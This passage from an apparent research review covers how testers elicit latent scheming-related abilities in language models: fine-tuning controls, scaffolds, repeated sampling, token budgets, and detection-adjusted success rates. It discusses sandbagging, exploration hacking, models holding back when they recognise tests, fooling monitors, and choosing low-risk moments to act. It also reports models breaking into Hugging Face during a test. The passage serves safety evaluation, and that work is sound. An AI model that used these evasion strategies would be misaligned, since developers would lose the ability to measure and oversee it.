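Suppose a stealthy strategy appears in 1 of 1,000 attempts and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the strategy's share from 0.1% to about 96%. If the strategy had started at one in a billion, the formula would raise its share to only about 0.002%. So a jump from almost no success to near-certain success is compatible with the model having had the ability all along. Li and Liu conclude that a gain in performance does not by itself show whether training revealed an ability or created it.

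### Controls that might tell them apart

#### The number of examples

If the model already has the ability, a little training should be enough to bring it out. *Bits That Count* reports that, in many cases, a few bits of information in a single example can bring out a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits the number of parameters trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

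If a model shows an ability after fine-tuning on only a few examples, this suggests that it already had the ability but doesn't prove it. The date trigger, for instance, is such a simple rule that a weak model might learn it from a few examples without any prior ability to deceive. Needing many examples is also ambiguous, since the model could be learning a new skill or the examples could be a poor match for one it has. The number of examples is most informative for a complicated ability, such as managing a long deception with several tools, because a few examples are unlikely to teach it.

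#### The learning curve

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, argue that accuracy, loss curves and sample counts do not cleanly separate revealing from teaching. Their alternative, excess description length, estimates how much generally useful information the model absorbs during training:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training example just before the model learns from it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Two models might both start at 1 bit of loss per answer and finish at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. If one drops to 0.2 bits after two examples, its EDL is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 bits. If the other improves steadily, so that its loss exceeds 0.2 bits by about 0.4 on average, its EDL is about 40 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the first looks more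 like a model that already had the ability.

The developer can repeat the training with datasets of different sizes. As the dataset grows, the EDL per example falls steadily if training reveals an existing ability, but may rise at first if training teaches a new one, because the model needs to learn several components before it can generalise.

Donoway and colleagues checked this by teaching models a skill in advance. After the models had learned multiplication in one notation, training on a related task looked like elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. As another control, they randomly shuffled the labels, which left nothing general to learn, and EDL fell almost to zero.

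A tester could in principle use both controls. But learning an answer format can distort the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that carries the answer. That is harder when an agent's success depends on dozens of tool calls. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from given answers. They tested it on tasks such as arithmetic and reasoning, and the same curves may not appear when a model learns stealth by trial and error.

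#### The same training on other models

A developer can give a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model reaches the same score, the training probably taught the skill, or the test is too easy. If only the stronger model improves, the result is less conclusive, because the stronger model may already have had the ability or may learn faster. An equally capable model that lacks the hidden ability would be a better comparison, but the developer of a frontier model is unlikely to have one.

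Kane, Jiao and colleagues make this kind of comparison for hidden behaviours in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026). They update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, then compare the result with full training and with control models or unrelated behaviours.

In one experiment, Kane and colleagues used the open model Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Ordinary test prompts did not reveal this habit. Training 5% of the parameters on examples of it produced 64% of the score that full training produced. The same limited training on two unrelated behaviours, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, produced 0%. When they trained all the parameters, the model could learn any of the behaviours, so this difference disappeared. This suggests that the heavy training best suited to measuring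 a model's maximum ability is poorly suited to showing which behaviours it had before training.

The method can also miss hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues built five models with different hidden behaviours, one of which was secretly leaving long tasks unfinished. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five models struggled to learn this behaviour, including the one that already had it. The researchers have not established the rates of false alarms and misses. They also tested behaviours the models were known to be able to produce, so the results show how to find a hidden tendency but do not directly show how to find a hidden ability.

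#### Held-out task families

The developer can train on some kinds of task and test on another. For example, it might train a model to hide changes to a log, then test whether the model can signal covertly to another model. If its signalling score rises sharply, the training probably removed a general reluctance or brought out a general skill the model already had, since it never showed the model how to signal. But the training could also have taught a new general skill, such as checking what the monitor can see.

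If the score does not rise, the developer cannot tell inability from sandbagging on that one family. The model in Clymer's collusion example would produce this result. Rotating the families through the training set reduces the problem because the developer then has a trained score for every family, though training may have taught the model the ability tested in some of them.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

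OpenAI has done this kind of training on a large scale for other dangerous abilities. Before it released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools to find out what a skilled attacker could turn the model into. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

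Wallace and colleagues began by rewarding the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0%. They then trained it separately for biology and for cybersecurity. The biology training combined web browsing with specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. They kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

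The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. But the trained model beat OpenAI's o3 model on only one of the company's internal tests, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

After cybersecurity training, the model's gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. The model had never refused these tasks and already had extensive agent training, so further training had less to correct. These results fit the less demanding view of elicitation.

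OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field, even with this training. This finding supports an inability claim much better than a score from the released version would have. On one biology test, the released version scored zero because it refused every question.

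Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have raised the scores. They did not give the comparison models the same training, so the comparison understates what attackers could do with rival open models and overstates how much gpt-oss adds to existing risk. That is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model.

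They also did not need to distinguish between fine-tuning that reveals an existing ability and fine-tuning that teaches a new one. An attacker with the weights can do either, so the estimate should include both. A study of unaided scheming would have to separate them, and would need training tasks for stealth and situational awareness that do not give away the answers. No developer appears to have reported a comparable study for those two abilities, though an unpublished one may exist.

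### Cost, access and danger

Fine-tuning for each ability takes far more work and compute than reusing one helpful-only model. The developer needs new tasks, a scoring method and a training run for every ability, and may have to repeat the work for every new model. The controls add further runs. These runs can take little compute on small models. Kane and colleagues used about 541 GPU hours for all their experiments, on models of up to 35 billion parameters. Frontier models and long agentic tasks would need much more. Clymer himself does not think companies need to manage all this complexity in the near term, as long as their simplifications are clear and well-motivated.

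Outside testers often cannot train the model. Kane and colleagues point out that some companies sell fine-tuning as an online service, which lets customers train a model without seeing its weights, and that a company could adapt such a service for auditors. Testers would also need a version of the model without refusals and enough control over the training to run comparisons. Without this access, they can judge the developer's account of the training but cannot check it by training the model differently.

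Training a model to hide its actions from monitors is also dangerous, because it may produce a model that is good at evading oversight. Someone could steal that model, or it could act against its developers during the experiment. Wallace and colleagues kept their trained weights private and published only a high-level account of the method, which guards against misuse by outsiders. Developers of a scheming model would also need to protect against the model itself, including by isolating it from real systems and using monitors it was not trained against.

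Developers can lower the danger by training component skills separately, such as spotting a monitor in a configuration file or keeping a false story consistent. But if the model then fails the full task, the developer still does not know whether it was unable to combine the skills or chose not to.

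## The view that elicitation cannot establish inability by itself

A developer can try only some of the ways to prompt or fine-tune a model. According to the most sceptical view of inability claims, a low score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do, however much elicitation the developer does.

### Why testing gives only a lower bound

Let A be the set of all possible setups, including those that involve further training, and let B be the smaller set that the testers try. If s(e) is the model's true success rate in setup e, then

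max s(e) over B ≤ max s(e) over A

Testers can raise the left side by adding setups to B, but they cannot learn from this how far it still is below the right side. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts. Nearly all of them are useless, but no theory lets testers identify the few that matter or rule out a large jump in score between one setup and the next.

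Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their main premise is that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have reached a model's best performance, while new scaffolds, further training and new ways of interacting with a model keep raising scores. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security holes, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% with several. If a developer had set the danger level at 50% and added a 25-point safety margin to the first score, the model would have passed with a total of 30%.

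A model can also learn during deployment. If it has most of the skills for a dangerous task, it may fail the test and then pick up the missing skill from something it reads. Barnett and Thiergart think this could happen even to a model that narrowly fails at every component skill. Testers are also limited to looking for abilities they have thought of.

Proponents of this view doubt that fine-tuning solves the problem. It may work where people can supply training data, but nobody has examples of a method that no human has discovered. This is a good objection to training on demonstrations, but a weaker one to reinforcement learning, which can find strategies that nobody thought of. But reinforcement learning makes only a finite number of attempts, and a model could use exploration hacking to keep the good strategies out of them.

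Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about misuse by people, because a developer can give its testers advantages over attackers, such as a model without refusals. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the weights. But a model acting on its own may be much better at using its abilities than testers are at eliciting them.

### The evals gap

Apollo Research makes the more practical complaint that developers and governments have tied important decisions to tests that are immature or do not exist yet. It calls this the "evals gap". A good set of tests can take a small team months, and mistakes are easy to make. SWE-bench originally had 2,294 software problems, but many turned out to be unclear or impossible to solve, so skilled engineers had to check problems by hand. More capable models also need more tests, and more complicated ones, because they can do more.

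Apollo treats weak elicitation as part of the gap, since testers have no principled way to measure how hard they tried. It compares the problem to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks before a release, but users usually find new ones within hours or days.

Apollo nevertheless believes that more money, people and time could close the gap. Critics asked why anyone should expect this to be possible even in principle. One argued that knowing a model cannot do something, whatever techniques people invent later, would require a nearly complete science of AI.

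Defenders of the idea gave up on strict guarantees and proposed forecasts. A developer that had spent $1 million and ten person-years on elicitation would predict how much scores would rise with ten, a hundred or a thousand times that effort. It would treat the model as dangerous if the upper end of the 95% range crossed the threshold. Another defender thought the data would be worth collecting even if scores followed no reliable trend, because the lack of a trend would itself be a reason for caution. It would be, but the developer still could not claim that the model was incapable.

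### METR on testing before release

METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), called pre-deployment testing "insufficient to ensure safety on its own", for reasons that had little to do with elicitation. Before a model's release, someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, and a misaligned agent can sabotage research during internal use or even during training. A perfect test just before release would come too late for all of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

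METR also reported that it "could not confidently upper-bound" the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, even though they did no better on its tests in 2024 than the best public model it had evaluated. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes similarly described their results for o1 as a partial assessment at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR says it now considers regular assessments of a whole company for misalignment much more promising than assessments of a single model at its release. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also proposes analysing developers' internal incidents and checking whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

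### Limiting the claim to one deployment

A developer can limit its claim to the product it plans to release, which settles many of the choices that make the search endless.

If testers draw 300 tasks at random from the real deployment and the model fails at the harmful act in every one, they can say with 95% confidence that its success rate there is below about 1%. Barnett and Thiergart accept predictions of this kind for tasks drawn from the same set, but point out that real tasks do not come from a standardised set.

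This reply works reasonably well for a narrow product, such as a model that sorts customer complaints behind one fixed prompt. It is weaker for a general agent, because a rate just under 1% would still allow almost 10,000 harmful successes in a million tasks. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a harmful success to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

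The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. If it recognises the test and holds back, more trials make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Long-running agents can also create setups during deployment that no tester tried, even if the developer changes nothing, because they write notes and instructions for themselves and build their own tools.

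### Repeating the tests

A developer can also limit its claim to a fixed period and test again when elicitation improves. If someone invents a scaffold like Naptime's, the developer reruns its tests and withdraws the claim if the score is now too high. This works well only if the developer can still restrict or shut down the model, which it cannot do once the weights are public, because nobody can recall them.

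The tests must also be run often enough. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways to miss the warning. The dangerous ability may appear before the next scheduled test, or it may appear at the same time as the weaker ability that was supposed to serve as the warning. A single improvement in elicitation could increase both abilities at once.

Faster progress leaves less time for testing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI abilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double the rate, models progress as much between six-monthly tests as they previously did between annual ones. Axios reports that the pace of development and soaring computing costs are putting pressure on the people who run the tests.

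Outside checks can arrive late as well. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. This disagreement is not direct evidence about scheming. But if Anthropic had limited its claim to three months, the claim would have expired before the review appeared.

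Repeating tests helps least when they all miss an ability for the same reason. If five tests each have a 20% chance of missing an ability, and the misses are independent, all five will miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if a model sandbags whenever it recognises a test of stealth, and it recognises all five, the tests together are no better than one. New tests add more if they give the model different evidence about whether it is being tested.

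### Accepting a probable limit

Most empirical science does not require proof of a negative, and a developer could reasonably make the weaker claim that its model is very unlikely to have an ability. Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to elicit an ability does not, on its own, provide strong evidence that the model lacks it. Whether they are right depends on how often the test would detect the ability in a model that has it.

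Suppose a developer begins with a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to about 9%. That is fairly strong evidence of inability, so Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too sweeping if anyone can establish such a detection rate. But if a model with the ability would successfully hide it half the time, the detection rate drops to 45%, and a failure leaves a 35% chance that the model has the ability.

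The forecasts that defenders of Apollo's idea proposed have a similar weakness. They work best if scores rise smoothly with effort, but scores sometimes jump, as they did from 5% to 71%. A model that is not trying causes a worse problem, because its score may stay flat at a low level however much effort the testers put in. Testers would expect the same flat line from a model that has reached its limit, so a developer who extrapolates from it would be most confident that the model lacks the ability when the model is actually holding back.

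### Evidence from outside the test

An inability claim can also draw on what people know about the model's general abilities. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, partly because Opus 4 was unreliable on agentic tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on such tasks, although it thought that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, might make the model reliable on many software tasks lasting an hour. METR still expected this to fall far short of the ability that sabotage would require, so the inability claim could hold despite some under-elicitation.

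METR was less satisfied with the evidence against sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that sandbagging would be very difficult for Opus 4 because Anthropic had trained the model hard for reliable performance. METR replied that Anthropic had not described this training in enough detail, since training on short tasks might not prevent sandbagging on long ones. Anthropic also argued that a model would gain little by looking weak, because people would use it less and give it fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might have reason to mislead researchers about the trend in abilities while it waited for a better chance.

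The argument that models are too weak in general to scheme has quickly become less convincing. By early 2026, METR had found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries. These weaknesses support the claim that models are unable to scheme, but a scheming model would have most reason to understate those same skills.

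Evidence about how models work is harder for a model to fake. METR concluded that the most capable model at each of the four companies it studied could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. That conclusion follows from the models' architecture, so it does not depend on how well anyone prompted them. Barnett and Thiergart limit their argument to methods that measure abilities from observed behaviour, so it does not apply to this kind of evidence.

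A METR researcher tested how much this limit matters by working inside Anthropic and playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR inferred that because current models have to write such plans down, they would have great difficulty defeating the monitors.

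For scheming prerequisites, this is better support than another round of failed prompts, because a person who was certainly trying took the model's place. But it covers only complicated plans. METR warned in its 2025 review that a model might hide simple misaligned goals without putting them into words, and an architecture that allowed long unwritten reasoning would remove the limit.

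## How much scaffolding, repeated sampling and longer reasoning add

The three views disagree first about how much a score can change while the model's weights stay the same. If better scaffolds, extra attempts and longer reasoning add only a few points, a modest safety margin covers the gain and developers can reasonably rely on careful prompting, but if these methods can triple a score, even careful testers may have missed most of what the model can do. Almost all the measurements come from coding, mathematics, hacking and puzzle games, so applying them to stealth or situational awareness requires asking whether the same causes would operate there.

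### Scaffolding

The main evidence for small gains is now old. In 2024, METR built a series of agents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, writing a small web service or answering science questions with a browser. In the same kind of simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded 5% of the time and the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts. In its best agent, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. That agent reached 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain over 30%.

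METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make an agent dramatically more capable once it has been competently trained for agentic work, but it listed reasons for doubt. It had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the jump to 30% may be too large. The tasks were not dangerous ones, and OpenAI's training may have left more room for easy improvement on abilities it did not target, which probably include stealth. Two open-source scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless choice of scaffold can easily lower a score.

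*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a review from the year before, reported much larger gains. It converted improvements into training compute so that it could compare them across tests that use different units. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to match it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools gave a compute-equivalent gain of at least 20 on those tests.

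Most of the techniques in the review gave gains of more than a factor of 5, and some gave more than 20. Several change the model's weights, but some that don't also gave large gains. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave a factor of more than 9 on many tests, and an agent scaffold gave more than 10 on a coding test, at about 80 times the running cost.

These factors are a poor guide to how large a safety margin should be. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often could only give lower bounds based on other people's papers. The gains also depend heavily on the task. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 times on tests of following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, thought the data were insufficient for forecasting. They wanted experiments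 that measure how well the techniques combine and how much they help on tests of dangerous abilities in particular.

#### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the choice of scaffold still made a large difference to one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored at best 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

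| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The model did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

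OpenAI had already found the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead of cutting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra show the same effect, which is useful confirmation because OpenAI has an interest in higher scores.

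A tester who saw only the Standard column would have had little reason to suspect any of this, because the scores at the three highest settings (54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%) suggest a model approaching its limit somewhere in the sixties. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

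#### Why the gains differ

METR added tools to an agent that already worked fairly well, whereas ARC Prize's second harness restored the earlier reasoning that a model had learned to depend on. OpenAI trains its models to build on this reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Under METR's own guidelines, losing the reasoning would probably count as a spurious failure, because a small fix removes the problem. The tasks also differ. Forgetting what happened ten moves ago is a serious handicap in a game whose rules the model has to learn by playing, but it matters less in a short programming exercise.

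GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra differ in too many ways for these two experiments to show that newer models gain more from a good scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, had already gained enormously from the Naptime scaffold, which supplied what the task required.

Discarding a model's private reasoning is a serious problem in a test of stealth. A model that deceives an overseer over forty steps has to remember what it has claimed, which traces it has removed and what it still has to do. If the harness discards its reasoning, the model may contradict its own story, and the testers will record poor stealth. They can avoid this error by checking that the test scaffold keeps at least as much of the reasoning as the product does. A developer that only ever runs the model in a harness that discards reasoning could fairly use the lower score, but could no longer rely on it after switching to another harness.

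These results are compatible with the less demanding view, which already requires a good scaffold. They are more of a problem for its assumption that testers can tell when their scaffold is good.

### Repeated sampling

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

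pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula applies to one task at a time. If a model has a 1% chance on every task, its pass@100 is 63%. If it has a 2% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, its average success rate is still 1%, but its average pass@100 is only 43%, because repeated attempts don't help with tasks it can't do. A tester who puts an average success rate into the formula will therefore overestimate how much repeated attempts help.

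Repeated attempts may also not be independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may make the same mistake every time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit multiple answers within one run without telling them whether they were right. On tests of software engineering, medicine and advanced mathematics, between 92% and 100% of these runs ended because the model had begun to repeat itself. Separate runs are more independent than answers within one run, but they still share any misconceptions in the model's weights.

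#### Choosing the good attempt

pass@k gives the model credit if any attempt succeeds, even if nobody could have said which one. Under best-of-n, the system generates n attempts and has to submit one of them, so it also needs a way of choosing. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, a trained verifier that picked the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem was worth more than a factor of 26 in training compute. Without a good selector, the benefit can disappear. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of turning scattered information into an orderly hierarchy, includes an experiment with three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra on each task. Choosing the best run with the reference answer in hand raised the average by 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the reference answer changed it by −0.2 points by one method and +0.5 by another, neither of which is distinguishable from nothing.

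Repeated attempts help more when the model learns which ones succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. A model writing software can often get this feedback itself by running tests. A model trying to fool a monitor usually can't, because overseers don't tell it when they have missed something. Testers know the outcome of every run, so they may overestimate a model's ability to scheme if they pick out its best attempt, which the model might not be able to identify itself. But a model can identify its best attempt if it has a copy of the monitor or can predict the monitor's verdicts well.

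#### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model fails a stealth task 50 times out of 50. The obvious estimate of p is zero, but the test is compatible with any p small enough that 50 failures in a row would be unsurprising. At 95% confidence, the largest such value solves

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 5.8%

If p is 5.8%, a model given 100 attempts has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once. The same record of zero successes is therefore consistent with a model that can never do the task and with one that will almost certainly do it within 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that pass@100 is below 5%, testers would need about 5,840 runs without a success, and they would still be assuming that the model was trying and that the test setup matched the real one.

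### Success before detection

In most benchmarks a failed attempt costs nothing. A failed attempt at scheming may be the last one, because somebody notices it. Suppose that each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability p, gets the model caught with probability q, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing, in which case the model can try again. The chance that success comes before detection is

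p + (1 − p − q)p + (1 − p − q)²p + … = p/(p + q)

If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt (p) and a 9% chance of failing and being noticed (q), it has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. Without detection, the same model would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and that chance would approach 100% with further attempts. A pass@k score from a test that ignores detection can therefore considerably overstate the danger. This also suggests that testers should report how often failed attempts would have been noticed, since halving q raises the model's chance of success exactly as much as doubling p.

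Detection limits the total risk, but weak elicitation still leads testers to underestimate it. If they measure p as 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, they will estimate the chance of success before detection at about 1.1% instead of 10%, which is too low by a factor of nine. Better elicitation may also lower q, because a more skilful model leaves fewer traces when it fails. With p at 2% and q at 3%, the chance of success would rise to 40%.

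The formula also assumes that one detection ends all further attempts. But a developer may run many copies of a model and may treat one bad act as an isolated bug. If 20 copies each have a 10% chance of succeeding before detection, and catching one does not expose the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

A model that chooses when to act can do better still. For example, a model might face ten equally common kinds of opportunity. In nine of them, an attempt never works and gets the model caught 10% of the time. In the tenth, an attempt works 10% of the time and carries no risk of being caught. Averaged over all ten, p is 1% and q is 9%, so a model that acts indiscriminately has the 10% chance calculated above. A model that recognises the tenth kind and waits for it will eventually succeed. This is best-of-n with the selection done before acting, and it requires situational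 awareness. Testers who order a model to attempt the task in every run measure how well it does when it acts indiscriminately.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A deployed model may handle millions of different requests, each with its own chance of producing the behaviour. If the chance for request i is pᵢ, pass@k takes the more general form

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate the chance of rare behaviors from a small sample of requests. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the behavior being tested. This gives the tester more information than a pass or a fail, because a request that has never produced the behavior may still have a measurable chance of doing so.

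Most of the risk comes from the few requests most likely to work, and Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If p is the chance that the worst request works, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by a roughly constant factor. For illustration, suppose the worst request in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of working and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. That reduces −log p by a third. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the worst request in ten thousand will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in a hundred thousand about 1.7%.

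To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They then made forecasts from a small part of the set and compared them with the results for the whole set. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. When forecasting the risk from the single worst request, the method guessed too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate by a factor of ten would still matter a good deal to a claim that a model is unable to scheme.

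The researchers also tried multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, with 100,000 system prompts. The estimated highest probability of the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the small sample had made that answer the more likely one. These questions concern propensity, and Jones and colleagues warn that the answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

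The method could in principle help a developer estimate how much risk remains when a stealth test finds no successes. But it can't extrapolate from zeros alone, and a forty-step deception that fails every time scores zero on every attempt. Testers might get further by scoring partial progress or by measuring the probability of each critical step. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and real requests come from the same distribution, so the method doesn't help if the model recognises tests.

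### Reasoning budgets

A run can also fail because the testers stopped it. To see how much this matters, they can give every run a very large budget and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. Plotting the fraction of runs that had succeeded by t tokens against t gives the score-against-token curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that if the curve is still rising when the budget ends, the final score is only a lower bound.

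McFadyen and colleagues turned this into a check. They compare the score y at the full budget with the score at half the budget, and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

If g, the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, is below 1, they describe the remaining growth as weak. A model that scores 40.0% with 5 million tokens and 40.2% with 10 million has a g of about 0.7, so its score counts as flat. If it scores 43% with 10 million instead, g is about 10 and the testers stopped too early.

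The check needs many runs. A team with 50 runs of one scheming scenario could easily mistake a rising curve for a flat one. One success in the second half of the budget already gives g ≈ 6.6, so the curve counts as flat only if that half has no successes. But zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, which would make g about 19. McFadyen and colleagues had up to 500 runs for each model and condition, though only 60 in mathematics.

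A model that never succeeds also has a flat curve. On a simulated network attack called *The Last Ones*, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off within the budget. The oldest seemed unable to get further, while the newest had already completed most of the 32 steps. The shape of the curve alone does not distinguish these cases from each other, or from a model that had decided not to try.

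#### Token budgets in tests of hacking

The clearest evidence that usual token budgets are too small comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments, run with the security company Irregular, in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, and older models levelled off sooner. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling.

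In the later study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to finish *The Last Ones*, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first and makes a model's time horizon look shorter. AISI estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases that estimate to about 14 hours.

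This is a concern for tests of scheming, where the most worrying plans are likely to be long. It also complicates the comparison with METR's 2024 experiment, in which the curves for GPT-4 had flattened by 500,000 tokens. Stopping there was reasonable for GPT-4 but would be too early for current models.

A larger token budget can't reveal much when the tasks are too easy. AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest short-form tasks, of up to 12 hours, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Testers need harder tasks to measure what a larger budget adds for these models.

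#### Where more tokens add little

Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests typically use with much larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
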